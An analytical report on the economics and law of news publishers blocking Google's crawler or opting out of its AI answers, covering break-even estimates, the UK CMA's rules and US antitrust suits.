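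A publisher that leaves Google today also loses fewer visits than it would have in 2014, because an AI Overview may have already answered the reader's question. In 2014, most people who saw an Axel Springer headline in Google had to click on it to read the news. Whether a publisher can afford to lose its remaining search traffic depends on how much that traffic is worth.

The effect of a withdrawal also depends on how long it lasts. Axel Springer's refusal lasted 13 days, long enough to lose clicks but probably too short for many readers to get used to visiting its sites directly. If a publisher left for a year, it might win back some readers, or they might settle on a rival.

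A company with many similar sites could measure the effect of blocking Googlebot more cheaply by testing it on a few of them than by withdrawing them all. USA Today Co., for example, could block Googlebot on a few randomly chosen regional papers and compare their visits and revenue with those of the others. The chosen papers might take a while to recover afterwards. Shehata told Digiday in July that publishers should consider "selective restrictions or controlled experiments" before blocking a whole site. No large publisher has released results from such an experiment with Googlebot.

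## When would blocking Google pay for a publisher?

Blocking Google's crawler pays if it brings a publisher more money than the lost visits did. For most large publishers it probably doesn't pay yet, because many of the lost readers would not come back by another route and nobody has shown that a block leads to new licensing deals. But publishers have less money to lose by blocking as Google sends them fewer readers each year.

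### The break-even calculation

Call the yearly income from visits that start on Google S. It includes advertising, subscriptions and affiliate commissions. Some share of that income, r, would survive a block because the readers would arrive another way, perhaps through an app or a newsletter. L is new licensing income that the publisher gets only because it blocked Google. Blocking pays when:

```
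L + rS > S,   which is the same as   L > (1 − r)S
```

For blocking to pay, new licensing income plus income from recovered visits must exceed all income from search. S must include visits from Discover, since blocking Googlebot ends those too. L excludes any deal the publisher would have signed anyway.

A hypothetical news site gets 100 million visits a month, 25% of them from Google, and earns $20 per thousand visits. Google's 25 million visits bring in $500,000 a month. If the site blocks Google and 30% of those visits return by other routes, it recovers $150,000 and loses $350,000 a month, or $4.2 million a year. If search traffic had already fallen by 30% before the block, Google's visits would earn only $350,000 a month, and blocking would cost $2.94 million a year.

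A publisher therefore has a reason to wait. The threat gets cheaper to carry out but no weaker, because Google would lose the same articles whenever the site left. But the saving comes from the 30% fall, which already costs the site $1.8 million a year.

The example assumes the site leaves for good. Mike Reed of USA Today Co. and Neil Vogel of People Inc. would both prefer a deal with Google, so a block might last only until Google agreed to pay. Six months outside Google would cost the invented site $2.1 million. If Google then paid it $1 million a year for three years, the site would come out $900,000 ahead. But Google might not pay, and the site would need at least a 70% chance of that deal to break even. It would need better odds if its traffic took months to recover afterwards.

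### What the sum leaves out

The $20 per thousand visits covers only what they earn immediately. Suppose one in every 10,000 lost visits would have produced a subscriber who paid $10 a month for a year. The site loses 17.5 million visits a month, so it also loses 1,750 new subscribers a month, who would have paid a total of $210,000 over the year. Twelve months of these losses add about $2.5 million to the yearly cost, bringing it to $6.7 million.

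Publishers may be gaining fewer subscribers through search, which would reduce this part of the loss from blocking Google. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, said search was "going off a cliff" as a source of new subscribers, Digiday reports, but her company still doesn't plan to leave it.

Income per visit could also rise, because fewer visits leave publishers with less advertising space to sell, and advertisers may pay more for what remains. The supply of publishers' advertising space fell by up to 40% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the advertising company Ozone in Digiday's July briefing. A publisher that blocked Google would benefit from any higher rates only on the visits it kept.

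Publishers' dependence on search varies widely by region. Search's share of North American publishers' page views fell from 21% to 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026). It fell from 19% to 13% in Northern Europe and from 43% to 35% in Southeast Asia, but rose from 41% to 46% in Africa. A typical African publisher would therefore risk nearly four times as large a share of its page views by blocking Google as a North American one.

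The 12% is well below the 21% of visits that Kint's figures imply for large American publishers, but the two samples differ, and people who arrive from search may read fewer pages per visit. Page views are the better guide to advertising income because each page carries its own ads, though visits matter more for finding subscribers.

### What would blocking cost People Inc.?

Google's share of People Inc.'s traffic had fallen to 21% by the second quarter of 2026. AdExchanger's *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?* puts it at about 70% five years ago. The published figures don't show a perfectly steady decline. Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* gives 24% for the third quarter of 2025, while AdExchanger gives about 30% from the next results call.

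The company publishes enough for a rough estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, $125 million of its digital revenue came from sources that don't depend on visits to its sites, such as events and licensing, according to Digiday. The other 57%, about $165 million, did depend on visits. If the 21% of visits that came from Google earned the average amount per visit, they brought in about $35 million that quarter, or nearly $140 million a year. If 30% of those visits returned, as in the invented example, blocking would cost about $97 million a year.

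The estimate is rough because the 21% covers the 19 main brands, while the revenue also includes smaller sites, and because a visitor from Google may be worth less than a regular reader. Even so, a cost of that size would explain why Vogel told investors in August that the scale "definitely tips" towards staying.

People Inc. earned $52.7 million from all its licensing in the third quarter, including from Apple News and AI companies. To cover a loss of $97 million a year, a deal with Google would have to bring in almost half as much as all of that licensing does. People Inc.'s licensing has grown 49% since 2025, which leaves it better able to survive a block but doesn't help to justify one, because Google was still crawling its sites during that growth.

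The income a publisher would lose by blocking Google has also fallen more slowly than the traffic. Tobitt (2026), in *People Inc not blocking Google ‘at the moment’*, reports that visits to the company's main brands fell by 22% in the year to the second quarter, but revenue from visits fell by only 1%, so each visit earned about 27% more on average. Timothy Quinn, the chief financial officer, said that advertisers were paying a premium as the supply of quality content shrank. Visits from Google fell by 40% over the same year, but if their value rose at the same rate, the income from them fell by only about a quarter.

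Higher rates didn't protect People Inc. for long. Its digital advertising revenue fell by 8% in the third quarter, according to *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026). The company is cutting 195 jobs.

A Japanese report on the same results, *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026), puts the fall in visits from Google search at 70% over two years and the share of digital revenue that doesn't depend on visits at 43%. The remaining revenue works out at roughly ten cents for each of the quarter's 1.61 billion visits to the main brands, or a little less if the smaller sites are excluded. That is about five times the two cents in the invented example. At ten cents a visit, the invented site would lose $21 million a year, rather than $4.2 million, by blocking Google.

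Vogel's public remarks also roughly indicate the break-even point. Fortune (2025) reported that blocking was financially unviable in September 2025, when Google supplied 25% to 30% of People Inc.'s visits. Vogel still judged it not worth doing when Google's share was 21%. So without a deal from Google, the company's break-even share must be below 21%.

Reaching that point may take a while. AI Overviews already appear on 82% of searches relevant to People Inc., according to its earnings presentation, or 90% according to Vogel. They can't spread to many more of those searches, so this cause of the decline should weaken, although AI Mode could still reduce visits further.

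### Can USA Today Co. afford to leave?

Reed has described the company's search revenue as small. The closest figure he has given is for indirect advertising, which other companies sell for it through automated auctions and boxes of sponsored links. Indirect advertising fell by 32% in the third quarter of 2026 and now brings in about $100 million a year, less than 5% of the company's revenue, according to Griffin.

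The $100 million in indirect advertising differs from the company's income from search. Some of it comes from readers who go straight to the home page, and the company would keep that part after a block. But the figure also leaves out money the company would lose, because readers who come from Google see advertisements that the company sells itself, and a few of them subscribe.

The 32% doesn't measure the damage done by search either. Trisha Gosser, the chief financial officer, told investors that indirect advertising had got worse even as the audience stabilised. She blamed the fall in digital advertising partly on the loss of an advertising partner and on Google's spam policy, which had reduced income from outside vendors. PPC Land reports that in the second quarter she had called search, the lost partner and a platform's policy change roughly equal causes. A site that had left Search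 would have no ranking to protect and could presumably ignore the spam policy, so blocking might even recover a little of the vendor income.

The roughly 63 million World Cup page views that came from search earned little money. At two cents each, they would have brought in about $1.3 million, or roughly 0.25 per cent of the company's revenue for one quarter. Reed can therefore be right that search revenue is small, even though search brought most of the audience for one of the year's biggest events. If the company blocked Google, the larger loss would be the chance to turn some of those football fans into regular readers.

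The potential loss is more significant over a year. The company's digital advertising brought in $79.8 million in the second quarter. If Google accounted for 21% of that revenue, matching its share of visits to the typical publisher in Kint's group, and 30% of the visits returned after a block, the company would lose about $12 million a quarter. The loss could be much smaller if, as Reed says, most search visitors are "one and done".

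USA Today Co. has little room for a mistake of that size. At the end of September it had $952.9 million of debt and $68.2 million in cash, and its free cash flow for the quarter was $4.3 million. It has also lowered its revenue forecast for 2026. With its November results, it announced a plan to cut yearly costs by $100 million, and Reed cited changes in search as well as inflation, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*.

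Licensing would be an uneven replacement for income from search. The company's revenue category that includes AI deals, other licensing and syndication brought in about $33.8 million in the first quarter, $20.4 million in the second and $21.3 million in the third. Lenders expect interest every quarter, so a company with this much debt might reasonably prefer a smaller, steadier income from search.

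Publishers with healthy subscription businesses are the most willing to consider blocking Google, executives told Digiday. USA Today Co. has 1.4 million digital subscribers, but digital subscriptions brought in only about 9% of its third-quarter revenue, or $46 million.

### Readers who type a paper's name into Google

A publisher's traffic report counts a reader who types "usa today" into Google as a search visitor, although that reader had already chosen the paper. Many of these readers would probably still reach the paper after a block, perhaps through a bookmark, the app, or the bare link that Google can keep showing for a site it can't crawl.

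The share of income that survives, r, depends largely on the mix of these readers and strangers. Suppose 80% of people who search for a publisher by name would return after a block, but only 10% of everyone else. A newspaper that gets 60% of its search visits from searches for its name would keep 52% of its search visits. A recipe site that gets 10% from searches for its name would keep 17%. If each earned $6 million a year from search, as the invented site does, blocking would cost the newspaper $2.9 million a year and the recipe site almost $5 million.

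The Daily Mail is probably closer to the paper in this example. It told Press Gazette that most of its search traffic came from searches containing its name and that more than half its users visited directly. But its example of such a search was "Mail Meghan Markle". Someone searching for that wants a particular story, so a bare link to the home page wouldn't help much, and once the Mail's articles had left the index, Google would offer other papers' stories about Markle.

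Strangers are less likely to return partly because many never notice whose article they read. *I saw the News on Facebook*, an older Digital News Report study, found that only 37% of people who reached a story through a search engine could name the news brand afterwards, compared with 81% of those who came to it directly.

Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* reports that links shared in private messages have made up for some of the lost search traffic, reaching 10% of all traffic in January 2026. This may be because regular readers are reading and sharing more, rather than because lost search visitors are returning.

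AI answers can slow readers down even when they know which site they want. MediaCat's *Branded searches are down* describes Eric Van Buskirk's analysis of 846,000 American search sessions. Among people looking for a particular site, 12% were still active on an ordinary results page after 21 seconds, compared with 46% when an AI Overview appeared. The delay may do little harm while the site is listed, since Agarwal and Sen found no measurable loss of clicks on such searches. If the publisher blocked Google, those readers would spend the extra time on a page with an AI answer drawn from rival sites and at most a bare link to the site they wanted.

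Some people who search on Google already pay for the publisher's work. The head of search at one publisher told Digiday that loyal subscribers increasingly start online with AI tools and Google's AI answers, and asked why the company would make its work less visible to them. A subscriber who can't find an article may see less reason to renew.

### What rivals would gain

When a site leaves Google's results, the pages listed below it move up. If USA Today had the top result for a match report and ESPN had the second, ESPN would take the top place without publishing anything new. USA Today's traffic report would show its own lost visits but not the readers ESPN had gained, some of whom might get used to reading about football on ESPN.

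A newspaper that blocked Google could lose visits to rivals even on original reporting it had paid for. Other sites often write up a paper's scoop within hours and credit the paper. Google could still list those versions and use them in an AI answer, since copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it.

Blocking Google withholds some kinds of work much more effectively than others. A match result is available from hundreds of sites. A newspaper's own restaurant review or long interview is harder to replace, although other sites can summarise those too. A local paper that is the only one to send a reporter to the town council may have more to withhold per article than a national title, but losing one town's news would matter very little to Google.

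Rivals would also gain less than they once did, because more readers would stop at the AI answer, but they would still gain something without giving anything up.

### Would it help to leave together?

Digiday suggests that large publishers could push Google to change its system if many of them limited its access. A group could withhold more content than any one publisher, and fewer rivals would remain to supply Google instead. But each publisher would do best if the others blocked Google and it didn't.

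The table below gives invented results for one publisher over a year, in millions of dollars compared with today. Leaving means blocking Google for six months, which costs $2.1 million, as before. Google pays each publisher that left $3 million to come back if many leave, but nothing if only one does. A publisher that stays while many others leave earns $1.5 million from the readers they lose, but Google doesn't pay it because it already has the publisher's articles.

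| | Other publishers stay | Many others leave |
|---|---|---|
| **This publisher stays** | 0 | +1.5 |
| **This publisher leaves** | −2.1 | +0.9 |

Staying is the better choice in both columns. But if every publisher stays, they all get nothing, whereas each would get $0.9 million if they all left. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

In this example, leaving together would be worth more than staying if Google paid each publisher that had left more than $3.6 million. At $4 million, leaving with the others would be worth $1.9 million, compared with $1.5 million from staying. Each publisher would then want to leave as long as it expected enough others to do the same, and the difficulty would be finding one to go first.

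Publishers don't know how much Google would pay, or whether it would pay at all. When Google tested Search without European news, its Search revenue held up. So a joint exit by a few dozen American publishers might not persuade Google to pay, unless it needs their articles much more for AI answers than for ordinary search.

### What competition law allows

In the United States, each publisher can decide on its own whether to block Google, but agreeing with rivals to do so could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans separate companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some such agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal without asking whether they had good effects.

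A joint boycott meant to make Google pay would look a lot like price-fixing. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to hire one, refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within weeks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, that the boycott was illegal, even if the old fees had been too low.

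Google's dominance probably wouldn't excuse publishers for agreeing to block it together. In 2013, a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with five book publishers to raise e-book prices at a time when Amazon dominated the market. An appeals court upheld the decision two years later and rejected Amazon's dominance as a justification. Under US law, a company that loses a private antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused.

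An agreement that sought only a separate control for AI answers, without mentioning money, might fare better in court, because a judge could weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. But Reed and Vogel have both said they want Google to pay, so their companies would find it hard to argue that a joint block had nothing to do with price.

Publishers can still block Google at about the same time, as long as each decides independently. Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement, though private messages between executives might. Public statements can also create legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against the coupon publisher Valassis, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to invite its main rival to stop competing for customers. A chief executive can tell investors when the company might block Google, but offering to block it if a competitor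 does too would be much riskier.

The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, introduced in Congress in 2021, would have given news companies an antitrust exemption to negotiate jointly with large platforms and withhold their content together. A Senate committee approved a version in 2022, but it didn't become law. The European Union and Britain also restrict agreements between competitors. Copyright societies such as Germany's VG Media can license many publishers' work together, but they are still subject to competition law.

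The rule against agreements applies only between separate companies, so USA Today Co. could lawfully withdraw USA Today and all its regional papers on the same day, but it would bear the whole cost of going first.

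## Does Google's AI opt-out make leaving Search unnecessary?

A publisher that only wants to keep its articles out of Google's AI answers no longer has to leave Search. At the end of August 2026, Google began offering website owners worldwide a setting that removes a site from AI answers but keeps it in ordinary results. But an AI answer written from other sites' articles can still appear above the publisher's link, and the setting doesn't make Google pay for the articles it uses. Few publishers seem to have opted out so far, partly because Google didn't show them until December how many clicks they would lose.

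### What the British regulator ordered

Google developed the setting while Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was preparing to require one. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA set rules for companies it has given "strategic market status", which means they have a powerful and lasting position in a digital market. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. It proposed a rule on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed the final version on 3 June, its first rule under this power. The rule runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws it.

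In its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the CMA relies partly on a power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside its search engine. This closely matches the publishers' complaint that they had to supply content for AI answers to get a full listing in Search.

Under the rule, Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and from grounding, both in Search and in other services such as the Gemini app. For grounding in Search, it must let them withhold a single page or one directory, such as a recipe section. Google must also extend the controls as its AI services change, and it may not get around an opt-out by obtaining the same articles elsewhere. For example, it may not knowingly pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, according to the CMA's *Interpretative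 Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*.

Google may still take opted-out articles from open-source datasets whose compilers obtained them legally. The CMA reports in its decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), that the Financial Times, DMG Media and Guardian Media Group were among those who warned that this exception could let Google ignore their refusals. The CMA kept the exception because anyone can use such datasets.

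The attribution rule is looser. Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit publishers clearly and accurately in AI answers and to give readers a clear way to reach the original page. But it may weigh this against the reader's experience, page design and the variety of sources. The CMA's draft guidance had referred to sources making a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links, and the CMA dropped the phrase as too ambiguous. The CMA also decided against a special complaints process for articles that Google credits wrongly.

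Google is not allowed to punish a publisher for opting out, such as by ranking its pages lower in ordinary results. The CMA adds that a publisher that opts out should not lose its snippets, which makes the opt-out much more attractive than the old nosnippet tag. This protection covers only ranking signals and design changes meant to disadvantage sites that opt out, and the CMA accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. Google is also allowed to promote the benefits of staying in AI answers, or to negotiate a deal with a publisher over whether it opts out. In a separate rule on fair ranking, the CMA (2026) also forbids Google from taking an opt-out into account.

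The controls must work for AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, so a newspaper in Ohio has the same rights over what British readers see as one in Leeds. The CMA chose this scope partly so that publishers that opt out would not lose traffic to foreign rivals that could not. It drafted the ban on retaliation more widely because publishers might fear that Google would lower their rankings in other countries.

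Many organisations that responded to the CMA, including the BBC, Cloudflare and Guardian Media Group, wanted it to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, which would have let publishers block the AI crawler themselves. The CMA judged separate crawlers and better controls about equally effective, and chose the controls as the more proportionate remedy. It pointed out that even with two crawlers, somebody would have to check what Google did internally with its copies of the pages. That seems right, although separate crawlers would have let publishers see how often Google fetched their pages for AI, which two respondents said would help in negotiations with Google.

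### The setting in Search Console

Google announced its opt-out on the same day as the CMA's decision, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The opt-out is a switch in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. A site that opts out does not appear in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI features in Discover, and Google does not use its pages to ground those answers. The site therefore gets no visits from these features. Google says it will not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search.

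Some British site owners got Google's AI opt-out first. On 31 August, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that it was rolling out globally and that everyone should soon have it. Neil Vogel of People Inc. had told investors weeks earlier that turning off Google's AI would also mean turning off search, but publishers with the new control could now turn off the AI and stay in search.

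The opt-out switch applies to a whole site and to all the AI features at once. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association called it a concern that publishers could not refuse the features separately (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*).

Wilson's association and DMG Media had asked the CMA to require separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They argued that publishers might feel they had to appear in AI Overviews because these are so prominent, and would then have to accept AI Mode too. Google replied that the two increasingly work as one product, since people can move from an Overview into AI Mode and keep their query. The CMA did not require separate switches, saying that more controls could make the choice too complicated. Google's description is fair, but Google is partly responsible for the problem it cites because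 it is merging the two features.

Google also resisted page-level controls, telling the CMA that they would require constant recrawling and impose costs on both publishers and Google. The CMA saw no evidence of this and noted that Google already offered similar page-by-page choices in other contexts. Google later confirmed that it could build the control but said it needed nine months, which the CMA granted.

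The finer controls could matter more to newspapers than the site-wide switch. A newspaper could withhold work that Google would find hard to replace, such as investigations, from AI answers while still allowing them to use its sports results. It would then lose clicks from AI answers only on the withheld pages.

### Why publishers waited

Google does not appear to have said how many sites have opted out. Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said in the autumn that "everyone is holding off". According to Abu-Fadel, Dicker said publishers didn't want to switch something off without knowing how much traffic it brought them.

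Publishers couldn't find out from Google how many readers its AI answers sent them. Google's first AI reports, described in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), counted a site's impressions in AI features by page, country, device and date. Search Engine Journal noted that the reports left out clicks, click-through rates and search queries. A publisher could learn that AI answers had shown its links a million times in a month, but not whether this had brought it 1,000 readers or 50,000.

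The CMA had given Google until 3 December to supply click data in the UK. A month before the deadline, Google still had nothing to announce, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026). Dicker expected the figures to arrive shortly before Black Friday, a bad time for a site that earns money from shopping guides to experiment with Google. They came four days after Black Friday, in the middle of Christmas shopping.

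Click data alone would not settle the question for other publishers. Carly Steven, who runs ecommerce and commercial editorial at the Daily Mail, said it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are". Even The Economist, which in July had been looking into the opt-out as an alternative to leaving Google, was in no hurry to use it. Josh Muncke said in the autumn that The Economist had not yet tested the controls and wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls".

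### Did Google meet the December deadline?

Google met the UK deadline for click data two days early and released the data worldwide, which the CMA did not require. Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that the rollout began on 1 December. Site owners can see their clicks and click-through rates from AI features. Google groups searches by topic instead of listing them because it says individual queries could compromise people's privacy.

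The CMA also wanted publishers to be able to recognise these clicks. Google now adds a tag to the web address when someone in the UK clicks through from an AI Overview or AI Mode. British publishers can use the tag to test Google's long-standing claim that its AI features send "higher-quality clicks", by checking whether these readers subscribe or read a second article more often than other visitors from Google.

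If a reader copies the tagged address and sends it to a friend, the friend's visit also looks like a click from an AI answer. Publishers therefore also have to check which site the visitor came from, as Southern (2026) explains in *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*.

Southern (2026) reports in *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* that Google published documentation the same week on how its AI search picks pages. The table lists what was due and what Google had announced by 5 December.

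| What Google must provide | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from AI answers by directory | 3 December 2026 | Site-wide switch available, no clear announcement of a directory version |
| Opt-out from AI answers by page | 3 March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Impressions, clicks and click-through rate | 3 December 2026 | Rolling out worldwide since 1 December |
| A way to identify clicks from AI answers | 3 December 2026 | Tag on UK clicks |
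| Explanation of how it chooses and credits sources | 3 December 2026 | New documentation on how AI search picks pages |
| No penalty for opting out | 3 December 2026 | Google says the choice is not a ranking signal |

The CMA doesn't appear to have ruled yet on whether this is enough. Google has to send it regular compliance reports, including data on how many publishers use each control, and the CMA expects to make Google publish at least a summary of them.

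### What the click data show

When Google released the new reports, it said that 50% of sites with daily impressions in AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the other half have the same or a lower rate in AI features.

The comparison also can't show whether AI answers reduce a site's traffic. A site's overall click-through rate includes times when Google listed its pages far down the results, where hardly anyone clicks. Suppose a newspaper's overall rate is 2% and its links in AI answers get 3%. By Google's measure, the newspaper would be doing well from AI even if its best article, which used to get 20 clicks for every 100 searches from first place, now got only 12 because an Overview sits above it.

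For *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked the reports for a group of websites on the first day. AI features brought a "noticeable minority" of the typical site's clicks from Search, usually at a click-through rate below the site's overall rate. Between the two periods he compared, impressions in AI features rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. A lower rate on many more impressions can still bring more clicks. Wilson-Beales says his sites are not a fair sample of the web, so his results can't disprove Google's figure.

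On most of the publishers' sites he checked, AI features accounted for a large share of visibility in Discover but a much smaller share of clicks. Readers may be getting enough from the summary to skip the story, or Google may be adding summaries mainly to stories that few people would have opened anyway. If readers are stopping at the summaries, a publisher could gain by opting out, provided its stories still appeared in the feed without them.

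News publishers also can't tell which kind of link people are clicking, because Google's help pages don't explain whether the new reports count clicks on Top Stories headlines inside an AI Overview. If the reports do count them, some clicks that appear to be on source links may be on headlines, which readers clicked long before AI answers existed.

### One site that opted out

Before the click data was available, one site used the opt-out to estimate that AI Overviews and AI Mode provided about 21% of its clicks from Google (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). Clicks on the site's ordinary listings may also have risen in the trial.

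A site that opts out stops getting clicks from AI answers, and the method uses the resulting fall in its total clicks to work out how many had come from those answers. This works if nothing else changes, but a rise in ordinary clicks would offset part of the loss, so the loss and the rise have to be estimated separately.

How much traffic a site loses by opting out depends on how much its ordinary clicks rise. Suppose a site gets 1,000 clicks a day from Google, 210 of them from AI answers. If it opts out and its ordinary clicks stay at 790, it loses 21% of its Google traffic. If they rise by 10% to 869, it loses about 13%. Ordinary clicks would have to rise by about 27% to make up the whole loss.

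A rise that large seems unlikely for most sites. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, clicks rose sharply when the whole Overview disappeared, but a site that opts out removes only its own link from the Overview. Some people who would have clicked that link may scroll down to the site's ordinary listing instead, but others will click a rival's link in the Overview or click nothing.

One site's result is also weak evidence about other publishers. A recipe site and a political newspaper appear in very different numbers of AI answers, and a site's traffic can change within weeks because of the news, the season or an update to Google's rankings. With only one site, these effects are hard to separate from the effect of opting out. The 21% is at least consistent with the "noticeable minority" that Wilson-Beales found.

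Publishers can now count their AI clicks without opting out, but the new reports can't show how many of those readers would have come through an ordinary listing instead. Once page-level controls arrive, a publisher could opt out a random half of its pages and compare them with the rest. This would be a much better test than opting out a single whole site, and would cost far less than blocking Googlebot from a few regional papers.

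### Arguments for and against opting out

The main argument for opting out is that it gives Google a reason to pay publishers. The CMA said the new tools would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". A publisher that stays in AI answers for free has little to sell, since Google can already use its content.

David Buttle, founder of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on AI standards, thinks Google is trying to avoid having to pay by sending just enough traffic from its AI products that publishers choose to stay in them. Google has recently made links in its AI answers more prominent and added rows of timely articles. It also promotes Preferred Sources, which lets people choose sites to see more often, and says its use has grown sevenfold this year. These changes benefit publishers, whatever Google's motive, but they also give them more to lose by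 opting out.

The main argument against the opt-out is that rivals will take the place of any publisher that uses it. If The Guardian opts out, Google can use the BBC and Sky News to write nearly the same answer about a budget speech, and link to them instead. Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews had become so prominent that publishers might feel unable to opt out. As with leaving Search, each publisher would do best if the others opted out and it didn't.

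Opting out risks less than blocking the crawler, however, because the publisher gives up only its links in AI answers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That share has probably grown since, because Google has shown more Overviews and put more links in them, and the one-site trial suggests it can be much higher for some publishers.

News publishers have a more specific worry that opting out could remove them from the Top Stories row. Wilson-Beales notes a report that this could happen when Google puts the row inside an AI Overview, though Google hasn't confirmed it. Google doesn't seem to show a second row outside the Overview, so if the report is right, a newspaper that opted out only to avoid the summary would also disappear from the headlines on those searches. That might conflict with the CMA's ban on penalties, depending on whether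 the CMA treats a Top Stories row inside an Overview as part of the AI feature.

Buttle also thinks publishers hesitate to opt out because the same switch covers AI summaries in the Discover feed. Many news sites depend so heavily on Discover that even a small risk there could outweigh any gain in Search.

### Opting out compared with leaving

The opt-out costs a publisher far less than blocking Googlebot. The invented news site earns $500,000 a month from Google visits and would lose $350,000 of that by blocking. If 21% of its Google income came through AI answers, opting out would cost it at most $105,000 a month. A 5% rise in clicks on its ordinary listings would recover about $20,000 of that loss.

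Opting out and blocking Google's crawler both keep a publisher's new articles out of Google's AI answers. Blocking also keeps them out of ordinary search, but that probably adds little pressure on Google, because its Search revenue held up when it tested Search without European news. So the opt-out looks like the better first move for a publisher that wants to make Google pay for AI answers. Mike Reed of USA Today Co. could opt out tomorrow without giving up the search traffic that brought most of the readers to his company's World Cup coverage.

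Blocking still has one practical advantage over the opt-out because the publisher enforces it. With the opt-out, Googlebot keeps fetching every article, and the publisher has to trust Google, or the CMA's monitoring, to keep those articles out of AI answers.

Neither opting out nor leaving Search removes the AI answer from the results page. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an AI Overview at the top of the page roughly halved clicks on the first ordinary result. A newspaper that opts out would probably not win back many of those clicks, because Google can usually write the answer from another site's article. The newspaper might win back more with a story that no other site has, at least until rivals rewrite it.

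The opt-out is therefore of little use to a publisher whose main aim is to recover lost readers. Recovering them would require Google to show fewer AI answers, or enough publishers to opt out that the answers became noticeably worse. The CMA has not ordered Google to show fewer AI answers or to pay for the articles they use. It has told Parliament that it is ready to propose further measures, including work on payment for content, if the rule doesn't secure "a fair exchange of value".

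## What have publishers won from US courts and the European Commission?

Publishers have so far won nothing from US courts over Google's AI answers. In 2026 Judge Amit Mehta in Washington, D.C., dismissed three antitrust suits before evidence-gathering began. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into the same practices on 9 December 2025 but has not announced a decision. EU law fits the publishers' complaint better, though a ruling could be years away.

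### The antitrust argument

Publishers say that Google requires them to supply articles for its AI answers if they want to appear in search. Because they depend on search traffic, they argue, Google can use the articles without paying, whereas in a competitive market it would have to pay. The publishers started with an advantage because Mehta himself had ruled in August 2024, in a case brought by the US government, that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

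To win, publishers had to fit this complaint into a category that courts recognise, and they tried two, tying and reciprocal dealing. Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take a second one, such as selling printers only to people who also buy the company's ink. Reciprocal dealing means selling a product only to customers who supply something in return. Chegg, an online education company, accused Google of reciprocal dealing in its 2025 suit, according to ThePrint.

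Reciprocal dealing fits the facts better, since publishers hand over articles and don't buy anything extra. But most of the important cases are old. John Mark Newman, a law professor at the University of Memphis, told Columbia Journalism Review that Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety, partly drew on history in making the same argument. In a well-known 1965 case, the Supreme Court ruled against Consolidated Foods, a food distributor that had bought a maker of dried onion and garlic and then pressed its own suppliers to use that company's products. Rival onion companies stood to lose sales for reasons unrelated to price or quality. Publishers have found it hard to point to a similar harm to Google's rivals.

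### Why the Helena case failed

Two small newspaper companies sued first, in 2023. Helena World Chronicle runs two news sites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers runs 22 from Mississippi. They wanted to represent every American online news publisher whose site Google had indexed since November 2019.

In July 2024, Google asked Mehta to dismiss *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al.* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Mehta ruled on 20 March 2026 that they would not.

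Mehta ruled that the publishers lacked standing to sue over Google's search monopoly. A private company can bring an antitrust case only if it suffered its loss in the market where competition was harmed, so US law generally leaves these cases to the monopolist's competitors and customers. Mehta treated the publishers as suppliers of content to search engines, whose lost profits and licensing fees were losses in the news business rather than in search.

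There is an exception for suppliers when buyers form a cartel to push down prices. The publishers made a similar claim, that Google's dominance lets it pay them nothing. But the exception didn't help them, because they had described the harmed market as the one where people use search engines, not one where search engines acquire articles.

The publishers also described themselves as customers who exchange their articles for search traffic. Mehta found no facts to support this. Google crawls as much of the web as it can, generally without paying, and the publishers had not described any agreement, written or spoken, to exchange articles for traffic. He wrote that they put their work online "in the hope that Google users will navigate there".

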